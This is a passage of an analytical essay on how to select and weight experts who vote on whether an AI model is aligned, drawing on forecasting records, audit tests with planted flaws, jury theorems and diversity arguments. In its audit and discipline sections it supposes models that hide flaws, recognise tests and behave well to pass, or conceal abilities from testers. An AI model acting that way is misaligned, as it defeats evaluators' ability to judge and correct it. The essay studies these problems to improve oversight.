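Still, evaluators under such confidentiality terms have publicly criticised the developers they evaluate. METR said in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that an Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR had seen five passages missing from the public version and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and had asked the company more than two dozen questions. Confidentiality is therefore a reason to fix the terms in advance. At a minimum, a voter should be able to say that hidden evidence affected her vote, and to show that evidence in private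 to everyone else in the electorate. Anthropic's terms with METR allow something like that statement, but the developer would have to clear the whole electorate before the evidence could be shared.

### Choosing the voters first

Alternatively, voters could be given access after they are chosen. Someone other than the developer would choose them for their knowledge and skill, and the developer would then have to show them the evidence, much as a court chooses jurors before they hear a case. Critics and academics whom no company would have invited could vote on the same evidence as insiders.

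Security is the main practical objection. Every additional person with access could leak trade secrets or, worse, the weights of a dangerous model. *Expanding External Access* considers leaks unlikely but possible, and adds that supporting outsiders would take up developers' staff time. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Casper and colleagues suggest several precautions, including secure rooms on the developer's premises and systems that let testers run any experiment on a model but not copy it. These precautions would reduce the risk of leaks but not the demand on staff time. The three investigators at OpenAI used about $400,000 of free computing credits. A panel of 60, split into 20 teams of three with the same budget each, would use about $8 million of credits for one verdict, and OpenAI's engineers would have to answer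 20 sets of questions.

It would be easier for the electorate to send a few testers on its behalf. The EU panel does roughly this when three of its members read a company's documents for the rest. Voters who expect the model to fail could nominate one team and those who expect it to pass another, so that the other voters depend less on a single account. Both teams would get the same access and work separately, like the teams in the auditing game. If the sceptics' team found nothing after a serious search, its report would probably persuade more people than any developer's assurance. If the teams disagreed, voters would at least know which experiment to ask for next.

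Nobody can yet force an American developer to accept this, since the pledges and the White House accord behind them are voluntary. A developer's willingness would probably depend on the consequences of refusing. If a model needed a favourable verdict before release, and voters could treat missing evidence as a reason to vote no, the developer would have a strong incentive to give them access. If the model could stay on sale until a majority voted to raise an alarm, as in the EU, the developer would benefit from secrecy, so access would have to be compulsory.

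## Does a good forecasting record earn a vote?

Two voters with the same access to a model can reach opposite conclusions about it, so it would help to know whose past conclusions turned out right. Unlike a list of publications, a forecasting record can show this, at least for the questions it covers, because the forecaster gave her probabilities in advance and anyone can compare them with what happened.

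### How to score a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score. For each question, take the probability the forecaster gave, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. The average of these squares is the score, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Suppose a researcher gives four events probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, and only the first two happen:

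[(0.9 − 1)² + (0.8 − 1)² + (0.7 − 0)² + (0.2 − 0)²] ÷ 4 = (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.49 + 0.04) ÷ 4 = 0.145

Someone who always said 0.5 would score 0.25. Most of the researcher's penalty comes from the event to which she gave 0.7, because squaring makes large errors count much more than small ones. Squaring also means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes that an event has a 70% chance expects a score of 0.21 if she says so, and 0.30 if she says 100%.

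*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) reports that the pooled forecasts of superforecasters, people who consistently outperform others in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.146, against 0.195 for regular forecasters (lower is better). Scores from different sets of questions aren't comparable, though, because anyone can score about 0.01 on events that happen 1% of the time by always saying 1%.

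That forecaster would also have perfect **calibration**, meaning that her stated probabilities would match how often the events happen, but she would never identify the rare case that mattered. A voter who gave every new model the same 5% chance of being misaligned could be well calibrated and still not help decide which model to stop.

### Do respected experts forecast better?

Between 1984 and 2003 the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics. In *Expert Political Judgment*, he reported that the experts barely outperformed a rule that gave each of three possible outcomes a 33% chance. They beat undergraduates, but the more experienced experts were no more accurate than the others, and experts did no better in their own field than outside it.

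Later results are more mixed. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examined forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Specialist knowledge therefore helps with some long-range questions, but nobody has shown whether alignment is one of them.

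Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested whether reputation predicts performance. They ran six workshops with 123 specialists in medicine, ecology, biosecurity and related fields. Participants introduced themselves, rated how well everyone in the room would do, and then estimated five to ten quantities from their own field for which the organisers already had the true values. People mostly agreed about who would do best, even when they had heard only a one-minute introduction, and they tended to rate experienced colleagues highly.

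These ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. The correlation between a person's status and the size of her errors ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 before the groups discussed the questions, and from −0.47 to 0.12 afterwards. A negative correlation means that higher-rated people made smaller errors. None was statistically significant, but the groups were small, and five of the six correlations after discussion were negative. Their average, weighted by group size, is about −0.18. If that reflects a real link, status explains roughly 3% of the variation in accuracy, which is too little to justify choosing voters by reputation.

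Burgman and colleagues conclude that testing people is the only way to find the accurate ones. They also found that average accuracy improved in every workshop after participants discussed and compared their answers. The group's average estimate then did about as well as its best-regarded member, or better.

### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed what he calls the classical model, a method for testing experts and weighting their answers. Its applications include melting ice sheets, information security and the global burden of disease, according to *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*.

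1. The organisers write seed questions from the experts' field, to which they know the answers, alongside the target questions that they actually want to settle.
2. For every question, each expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure. She should think there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the low figure, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one, and a 95% chance that it is below the high one.
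3. The organisers calculate her calibration score from the seed questions. If her probabilities are accurate, about 5% of the true values should fall below her low figures, 45% between low and middle, 45% between middle and high, and 5% above. The score is the probability of a mismatch at least as large as hers if her probabilities were accurate.
4. They calculate her information score, which is higher when her ranges are narrow compared with a background range that covers all the experts' answers.
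5. They set a cut-off for calibration, and anyone below it gets a weight of zero.
6. Everyone else gets a weight proportional to calibration multiplied by information. The organisers scale the weights to add up to 1 and use them to combine the experts' answers to the target questions.

The calibration score compares the observed share of true values in each of the four intervals (s) with the expected share (p). If the expert is accurate, 2N × Σ s ln(s ÷ p) roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, where N is the number of seed questions.

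Suppose there are 20 seed questions, so the expected numbers of true values in the four intervals are 1, 9, 9 and 1. Expert A gets 2, 8, 8 and 2, for a calibration score of about 0.62. Expert B gets 5 in each interval, so half the true values fell outside ranges that she thought would miss only a tenth of them. Her score is about 0.0001, so with a cut-off of 0.05 she gets no weight, however narrow her ranges are. If Expert C has a calibration score of 0.30 but an information score 1.5 times A's, A gets 58% of the weight and C gets 42%.

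Colson and Cooke, in *Expert Elicitation*, reviewed 33 applications of the method from 2006 to March 2015 and found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. If the EU's 60 panel members did no better, fewer than 20 of them would pass a test of statistical accuracy.

It is less clear how much the weights improve on treating everyone equally. They gave better results in 32 of the 33 studies when researchers judged them on the same seed questions that had set the weights, but that is an easy test. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* describes a stricter test that sets the weights using some of the seed questions and checks them on the rest. When 80% of the questions set the weights, the weighted combination had only 75% of the statistical accuracy of equal weighting. But its ranges were narrower, and therefore more informative,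 and it scored higher in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that multiplies accuracy by information. Cooke co-wrote most of this evidence for his own method, so an independent check would be welcome.

An engineer who needs a usable estimate may accept this loss of accuracy in return for narrower ranges. It is harder to accept in an alignment verdict, where the worst mistake is to be confident and wrong. Some of the method's benefit doesn't depend on weighting experts differently. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) found that the method reduced prediction error by 58% compared with averaging experts' best guesses, but that combining their full ranges with equal weights reduced it by 29%.

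### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was the largest attempt to compare experts with proven forecasters on AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit whose chief scientist is Tetlock, ran it from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics.

According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members of the combined groups argued and forecast again. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the exercise.

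The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to pay out prizes, so for long-run questions they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. Tetlock et al.'s *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) recommends this method for subjects where feedback on accuracy is slow. It gives people a reason to take the questions seriously, but it can't expose a mistake that everyone shares, because it rewards the people who best predict that mistake.

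The two groups disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's views. They suspect that people looked for evidence to confirm their views, especially on questions so distant that they would never be embarrassed by a wrong forecast. The participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

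The debate may have been too thin to change minds. In comments on the blog Astral Codex Ten, one participant complained that most people worried about AI understood machine learning only superficially. Another said that only about a third of his group joined the discussion, and that the organisers had apparently counted him as a superforecaster when he wasn't one. These are individual recollections and may not be typical.

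The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their minds. This could be a good way to write seed questions, because both sides agree in advance on what would count as evidence.

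### Did the better forecasters see less risk?

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Institute reports that superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate, and that both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters could not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend.

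The experts forecast AI more accurately, although both groups expected much slower progress than occurred. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY test mathematics, general knowledge and reading, respectively.

| What happened | Probability from domain experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score that AI reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score that AI reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score that AI reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
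| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

On the Olympiad question, these probabilities give squared errors of about 0.84 for the experts and 0.95 for the superforecasters. A forecast of 50% would have given 0.25. Choosing voters by their general forecasting record would have favored neither group, but choosing them by their record on AI questions alone would have favored the experts.

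The Institute also checked whether people who had been more accurate so far gave higher or lower estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant. These results therefore give no reason to trust the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk because of their forecasting skill, and they don't support the worried experts either. But 38 questions measure skill only roughly, and that noise would hide a modest correlation.

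### What the current panel has missed

The Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes monthly forecasts from 339 experts in industry, academia and policy. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, who earned their records in geopolitical tournaments, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

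In a late 2025 survey, the median expert expected the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. A reader pointed out that a score of 33% meant solving five problems, only two more than earlier models had solved between them.

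The next example is harder to explain away. In April and May 2026, the panel forecast how long a software task an AI model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, with length measured by the time a skilled person takes. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey closed.

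Todd (2026), a writer on AI who sits on the panel, compared these and other forecasts with 18 months of results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, while AI experts had underestimated it by less. But he chose which forecasts to compare, and some forecasts overestimated progress. Forecasters expected scores near 90% on one coding benchmark by the end of 2025, and models ended the year at around 80%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

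Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* offers two explanations for why people with excellent records elsewhere would do badly at forecasting AI. Good forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened and adjust a little, which may be the wrong approach to a technology that follows its own steep trend. Alternatively, the misses may share a single cause. If AI progress in general was faster than people expected, then mathematics, programming and revenue would all have exceeded forecasts together, and a dozen misses would be much weaker evidence of bad judgement than they appear.

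### Too few questions

Suppose one candidate gets 80% of yes-or-no questions right in the long run and another gets 70%. That is a big difference in a voter, but it takes a lot of questions to detect. If the candidates answer separate sets of questions, and the organisers use the usual 5% two-sided test and want an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number each person must answer is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290

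The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and are set by the two error rates. The middle bracket measures how much luck affects the two scores, and the last bracket is the gap between the candidates.

Giving both candidates the same questions can reduce the number needed to compare them. If one is right and the other wrong on only 20% of the questions, about 155 are enough. Related questions increase the number needed, because a single surprise can settle many of them at once. If the questions come in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.3 between a candidate's results within each group, the number needed rises from 290 to about 1,070. *Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking* calls this an unsolved problem in measuring forecasting ability.

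These numbers are achievable for general forecasting. Metaculus, a forecasting site, scored entrants on 297 questions in one tournament in early 2026. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) used 1,417 questions about past events to detect differences in Brier score as small as 0.004 between AI forecasters. The study could use past events because it limited the AI systems to a fixed set of documents, but human candidates may already know what happened.

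Resolved questions about AI risk accumulate more slowly. The Persuasion Tournament had 38 resolved questions after three years, and most were not about AI. With 38 questions, the weaker candidate in the example would still have about a one-in-five chance of matching or beating the stronger one.

### From benchmarks to alignment

Even 290 questions would help only if they tested the right skill. Most questions about AI that resolve quickly concern test scores, revenue or computing power. A candidate could do well on them by extending past trends, as the simple formula in the tournament did, without any view about why a model behaves as it does.

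Some of the best recent records on AI progress belong to people who disagree sharply about its dangers. Todd judges that the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic, and he rates *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70–90% of the speed it described. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of that scenario, signed the Statement on Superintelligence, while the company leaders are trying to build what the Statement would prohibit. A rule that gave votes to people who predicted fast progress would admit both camps, and their records would not help the other voters choose between them.

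AI systems would also qualify under the rule. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times) reports that an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, and that other AI systems came second and fifth. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found in July that AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its main test. Hardly anyone would want AI systems to vote on whether AI is aligned, but even if they were excluded, a human candidate could copy their forecasts to build an excellent record, so any forecasting test would have to be supervised.

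### Mistakes that nobody scores

A voter who wrongly calls a model aligned may never lose points for it, since a misaligned model can behave well for years. Scoring forecasts of disaster instead doesn't solve the problem. If a model has a 10% chance of causing a disaster each year, there is still a 35% chance that ten years will pass without one. In that case, a voter who said 1% will have a better Brier score every year than a voter who correctly said 10%. A bad enough disaster would also prevent anyone from scoring the forecasts.

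Overly cautious votes can also go unscored. If a "not safe" vote keeps a model off the market, nobody finds out how it would have behaved after release. Under the Statement on Superintelligence, a voter who always voted "not safe" might never be shown to be wrong.

Organisers could ask a later panel of experts to decide who had been right. LEAP does something similar with artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can outperform skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work. It asks when more than half of its own panel members will agree that such AI exists. This works for a survey of opinion, but it would be circular in an alignment vote, because the organisers would already need a reliable electorate to score the candidates for it.

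### Would audits make better seed questions?

Testing candidates on models with planted flaws avoids several of these difficulties. The organisers know what they planted, so they can score a false "safe" verdict the same day. They can also include clean models, so that a candidate who suspects every model loses points. Candidates would examine a model's behaviour and state how likely it is to have a hidden flaw, which is close to what they would do as voters.

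A test like this could exclude bad judges much more easily than it could rank good ones. Suppose a candidate judges 20 models, half of them flawed, and gives each either a 0.9 or a 0.1 probability of being flawed. To beat the Brier score of 0.25 she would get by always saying 0.5, she must be on the right side for at least 15 models. She would have about a 2% chance of this if she guessed at random, 42% if she was right 70% of the time, and 80% if she was right 80% of the time. The test is therefore more suitable as a minimum requirement, with equal votes for those who pass, than as a source of Cooke-style weights.

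The time required is another reason to keep the test short. If each model took the full three days that teams had in Anthropic's auditing game, a candidate would need 60 days to audit 20 models and more than two years of continuous work to audit 290. Allowing less time per model would shorten the test, but it would favour people who work quickly over people who find subtle flaws. The *AuditBench* models also share only 14 kinds of planted behaviour, so a candidate could pass several questions by learning to recognise one kind.

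Burgman and colleagues argue that whoever needs the estimates should set the test, with questions like the ones the experts will eventually face. A test covers only the flaws that somebody thought to plant, so independent researchers and critics, as well as developers, should contribute some of the models. Experts may be willing to take such a test. Only one of the 124 people in Burgman's workshops refused to answer, although they had much less at stake than voters on a frontier model would.

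Audits test judgement only about existing models, so organisers could also ask candidates for written predictions about the next release, such as whether outside testers will catch it hiding an ability. These predictions would at least concern behaviour instead of exam scores. But ten predictions per release, at three releases a year, would give each candidate only 30 results annually, so reaching 290 would take almost ten years.

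## How varied should the voters be?

An audit test can show whether each candidate is good enough to vote, but it can't by itself show whether they will all be wrong at the same time. Twenty people who trained in the same laboratory could each pass the test and still share a blind spot. How much this matters depends on why majorities can be more reliable than individuals.

### The jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, considered a group that decides a yes-or-no question by majority vote. He assumed that one answer is correct, that every voter has the same probability p of choosing it, and that the voters are independent, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If p is above one half, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. For nine voters who are each right 70%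 of the time, the probability of a correct majority is:

Σ (from k = 5 to 9) C(9, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(9−k) ≈ 0.90

Here k is the number of voters who are right, and C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of nine.

If p, each voter's chance of being right, is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. Suppose a misaligned model hides its flaw so well that each voter has only a 40% chance of recognising it. A majority vote among nine voters would catch the flaw 27% of the time, and one among 61 voters only about 6% of the time. Voters who are right about most models could still be more likely wrong than right about the most dangerous ones.

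The theorem also requires that the question have a correct answer. The question of whether a model has a hidden goal has one, but the question of how much risk people should accept may not.

Independence is the hardest assumption to meet. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue that independence conflicts with competence. People usually become competent by learning from the same sources as their colleagues, which also gives them some of the same misconceptions.

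### What shared mistakes cost

Suppose that for one model in five, the developer's tests have a flaw that misleads all nine voters. For the other models, each voter is right 87.5% of the time, independently of the others. Each voter is still right 70% of the time overall (0.8 × 0.875), but the majority is right only about 80% of the time instead of 90%. Nine thousand voters would do no better, because the flaw would mislead all of them too.

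There is a simple formula for the cost of shared errors when people give numerical estimates, such as how often a model will disobey, and the organisers average them. Suppose there are n people, their errors all have the same variance σ², and the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average is then σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n, whereas for independent people it would be σ² ÷ n. The group is therefore worth this many independent people:

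effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 60 people and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of independent voters is 60 ÷ 30.5, or about two. Doubling the group to 120 would add less than 0.02, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which here is two.

More varied voters can lower the average correlation. Suppose that errors correlate at 0.5 between two people from the same discipline and at 0.1 between people from different disciplines:

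| Electorate | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 60 people from one discipline | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 30 people from each of two disciplines | 0.30 | 3.2 |
| 10 people from each of six disciplines | 0.16 | 5.7 |
| 2 people from each of six disciplines | 0.14 | 4.8 |

The 12 people in the last row provide more independent information than the 60 in the first. But this assumes everyone is equally accurate, and it would be easy to find people whose errors are independent because they know nothing about AI. The two correlations are also made up, because nobody seems to have measured them among alignment experts. People from different disciplines may still read the same reports or depend on the same funders, so their errors may correlate more than the table assumes. The formula also applies to averaged estimates, so an effective number of two doesn't mean a majority vote is as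 accurate as two people.

### How much more should a better voter count?

If voters are independent and their accuracy is known, the best weight for a voter who is right with probability p is log(p ÷ (1 − p)). This is because each vote for an answer multiplies the odds on that answer by p ÷ (1 − p), and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The rule assumes that each voter is equally accurate on aligned and misaligned models. If a false "safe" is worse than a false "not safe", the organisers should require a higher total for "safe" but keep the weights the same.

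With natural logarithms, a voter who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, one who is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, and one who guesses at random gets zero. If the voters judge independently, the 90% voter should outvote two 70% voters but lose to three, whose weights add up to 2.54. But if those three always vote the same way because they rely on the same test, they should get a combined weight of only 0.85, and the 90% voter should win.

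Setting the weights also requires knowing p, which a short test measures imprecisely. A candidate who is right about 16 of 20 models has an estimated accuracy of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. Her weight could be anywhere from roughly 0.25 to 2.8, which is another reason to use such a test only as a minimum requirement.

### Does diversity beat ability?

Hong and Page (2004) go further in a well-known argument that a varied group can beat a group of the best individuals. They base it on a simulation and a theorem in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. By diversity they mean differences in how people approach a problem, which need not match differences in race, gender or age, according to the University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks*. Quotas for nationality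 and gender, like those of the EU and UN panels, could therefore produce this kind of diversity only indirectly.

In Hong and Page's simulation, computer programs search for the highest of 2,000 random values arranged in a circle. Each program has three step lengths between 1 and 20. A program with steps of 12, 4 and 13 checks the value 12 places ahead and moves there if it is higher, then tries 4, then 13, and keeps going until none of the steps helps. Ten randomly chosen programs working together did better than a team of the ten programs that did best alone. The best programs tended to search in similar ways, so they got stuck in the same places.

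In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson reproduced this result but rejected the conclusion. In her run, three of the ten best programs used the same step lengths (6, 10 and 17) in different orders. She objected that random choice, rather than diversity, may explain the random team's success. Teams she built to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure did worse than the median of 200 random teams.

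She is harsher about the theorem, which she says is incorrect as stated and trivial once corrected. It assumes that no program can always find the answer alone, that all of them together always can, and that extra copies of a program add nothing. In her example, there are six different programs. If someone draws 50 at random, with repeats allowed, the group will almost certainly include all six and find the answer. If someone draws 10,000 and keeps the best 50, those will almost certainly all be copies of the best program, which sometimes fails. The random group does better because it contains every program, including the best one. People hiring staff or choosing voters don't have to choose between a group with every kind of candidate and 50 copies of the same one.

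Thompson's critics dispute much of this. Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, calls her mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, but finds considerable value in her discussion of random choice. *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* defends diversity as the explanation and argues that her objection shows the need for clearer measures of it. On the other side, *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) argues that ability can still win in a fair comparison, even when the able group is fairly uniform. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicated the models and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but the models can't reliably show when.

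Whoever is right about the simulation, the theorem can't apply to a vote with only two options, the type of decision that *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* (2015) examines. Suppose the options are "safe" and "not safe", and "not safe" is correct. The theorem assumes that nobody moves from a better answer to a worse one, so anyone who starts at "not safe" stays there. It also assumes that each person fails to reach the correct answer from at least one starting point, which here can only be "safe". Everyone who starts at "safe" therefore stays there, which contradicts the theorem's assumption that somebody can always improve on a wrong answer.

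Hong and Page's idea is more useful for the investigation before the vote. Suppose researchers A and B each find 16 of 20 planted flaws and miss the same four, while C finds only 14 but catches all four that A and B missed. A team looking for flaws should prefer A and C to A and B, because C can show A the four she missed. If the three just voted on each model, A and B would outvote C on those four. The programs in the simulation could also tell which of any two values was higher. Investigators can do something similar when one of them produces a transcript of a model lying, but it is much harder to recognise a convincing argument that a model is safe.

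### When does agreement indicate knowledge?

Even a large and varied group can agree for bad reasons. Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, argues that outsiders should trust a consensus when shared knowledge is the best explanation for it. He gives three conditions, each of which a group can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

1. Social calibration: the members use the same standards of evidence, the same formal methods and the same basic description of what they are studying.
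2. Apparent consilience of evidence: several different kinds of evidence seem to support the conclusion.
3. Social diversity: the people who agree have varied backgrounds and interests.

The first condition excludes cases where people agree on wording but not on its meaning. Delegates to the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo endorsed a text with key terms, such as "family planning", that they could interpret differently. Experts could likewise agree that a model is "aligned" when some mean that it obeys its operators and others that it benefits humanity.

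Miller's second and third conditions are meant to exclude consensus that comes from shared or coinciding biases. For about 30 years, doctors agreed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers, when the main cause was bacteria. Three separate influences favoured the wrong answer. An influential 1954 paper had seemed to refute the bacterial theory, physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in, and drug companies earned more from patients who took antacids for years than they would from a single course of antibiotics.

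Miller uses a thought experiment to explain why varied evidence is not enough. Suppose several kinds of study all find that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, and we then learn that tobacco companies supported them all. The evidence is as varied as before, but the companies' influence now explains the agreement better than knowledge does. Miller would want agreement from people with different financial ties, and from smokers as well as non-smokers. He compares this diversity with random assignment in a medical trial, since both also help control for influences that nobody has thought of.

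An alignment verdict today would meet these conditions only partly. Behavioural tests, studies of a model's internals and records of its use are different kinds of evidence, but the developer often produces or controls all of them. Calibration is probably the bigger problem, because alignment researchers have no settled methods. Adding disciplines would increase diversity but could make calibration worse. Miller answers that people can share standards of evidence without sharing a theory, as physicists do when they use the same equations for quantum mechanics but disagree about what the equations mean. Alignment has nothing like those equations yet, but voters could at least agree beforehand on what "aligned" means and which results would count against it.

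Miller also points out that insisting on independence can go too far, because people often reach better conclusions by criticising each other's reasoning. Burgman and colleagues likewise found that average accuracy improved after discussion. Voters could get some of the benefits of both independence and discussion by recording their judgements privately, then discussing the evidence and voting again. Comparing the two rounds would show how much opinion had shifted, and the voters could ask whether new evidence or a persuasive colleague had caused any change.

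### What each discipline can judge

The 1,000 trials in which a model never disobeyed show why one discipline is unlikely to be enough. People from six fields would have different questions about the same result:

| Discipline | A question about the 1,000 clean trials | Part of the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | What did training reward, and would the next model learn the same behaviour? | What the tests show; what they imply for stronger models |
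| Security | Could the model have recognised the tests and behaved well in order to pass? | What the tests show |
| Safety engineering | If the model did disobey, which safeguards would catch it, and could they all fail together? | What the tests imply for real use |
| Statistics | Were these 1,000 separate trials, or ten situations repeated 100 times? | What the tests show |
| Social science | Will customers switch off the monitoring because it slows them down? | What the tests imply for real use; how much risk people will accept |
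| Philosophy | Is obedience the right measure if an operator asks for something harmful? | What "aligned" means; the reasons for accepting a risk |

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes two of these tasks. One is to judge whether the things researchers can measure, such as honesty in a test, help much in predicting how a model will act when it could do serious harm. The other is to combine pieces of evidence that share assumptions or methods. Bowkis and colleagues warn that people who misjudge how far the evidence overlaps could reach a badly wrong conclusion even when no single piece of it is mistaken. Machine-learning researchers, security experts and philosophers could all help with the first task, while the second is much closer to what statisticians do.

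A panel needs at least one or two people from each relevant field in the discussion, but it has less reason to give each field a sixth of the votes. One statistician can explain to 59 colleagues why the trials weren't independent, and if they understand her, the point will influence all 60 votes. Without a statistician, everyone may miss it. Philosophers can help clarify the choice about acceptable risk, and social scientists can report what the public thinks, but neither group has a special right to make that choice.

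### The trap in splitting up the question

It may seem natural to go further and let each group of specialists vote only on the part it understands. Suppose that calling a model safe requires two premises: the tests are valid, and the model passed them. An electorate consists of three equal blocs:

| Bloc | Are the tests valid? | Did the model pass? | Is the model safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
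| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each premise wins by two to one, so a panel that voted on the premises would approve the model. But two of the three blocs think the model hasn't been shown to be safe, so a panel that voted on the conclusion would reject it. This happens even though nobody in the example is inconsistent or votes strategically. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have studied this problem, known as the discursive dilemma.

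The gap can grow with the number of premises. If a different fifth of the voters rejects each of five premises, every premise has 80% support but no voter believes them all. A safety argument for a frontier model could easily depend on more than five premises.

Separate panels of specialists make the problem harder to notice. If test designers vote only on whether the tests are valid and testers vote only on whether the model passed, nobody records an opinion on the whole argument. Each panel may also assume that the other has checked something neither has. For example, the designers might mean that the tests are valid for a chatbot, while the testers assume they are also valid for an agent that runs a company's servers.

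The advantage of voting on premises is that it is more likely to approve a safe model. Suppose nine voters judge two premises, and each voter is right about each premise 70% of the time, independently. If both premises are true, voting on the premises approves the model 81% of the time, whereas voting on the conclusion approves it only 48% of the time, because a voter has to be right about both premises to say "safe". If one premise is false, voting on the premises wrongly approves the model about 9% of the time, compared with 2% for voting on the conclusion. A company that wants to release a good model would therefore prefer voting on the premises, while someone who mainly fears approving a bad one should prefer voting on the conclusion.

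One solution is for specialists to report on their own premises, including how they disagreed, and for the whole electorate then to vote on the conclusion. If the organisers want to decide by premises, they should have the same people vote on all of them and require more than a simple majority for each. To guarantee that a majority accepts every premise, each needs more than 75% support if there are two premises and more than 90% if there are five.

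### Should AI systems vote?

AI systems could add a different kind of variety, and they already do some alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten known problems in small models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). The agents read the literature, proposed and tested training methods, and used the scores to improve them. For all ten problems, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

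On all seven problems for which 28 experienced researchers had submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. But the agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

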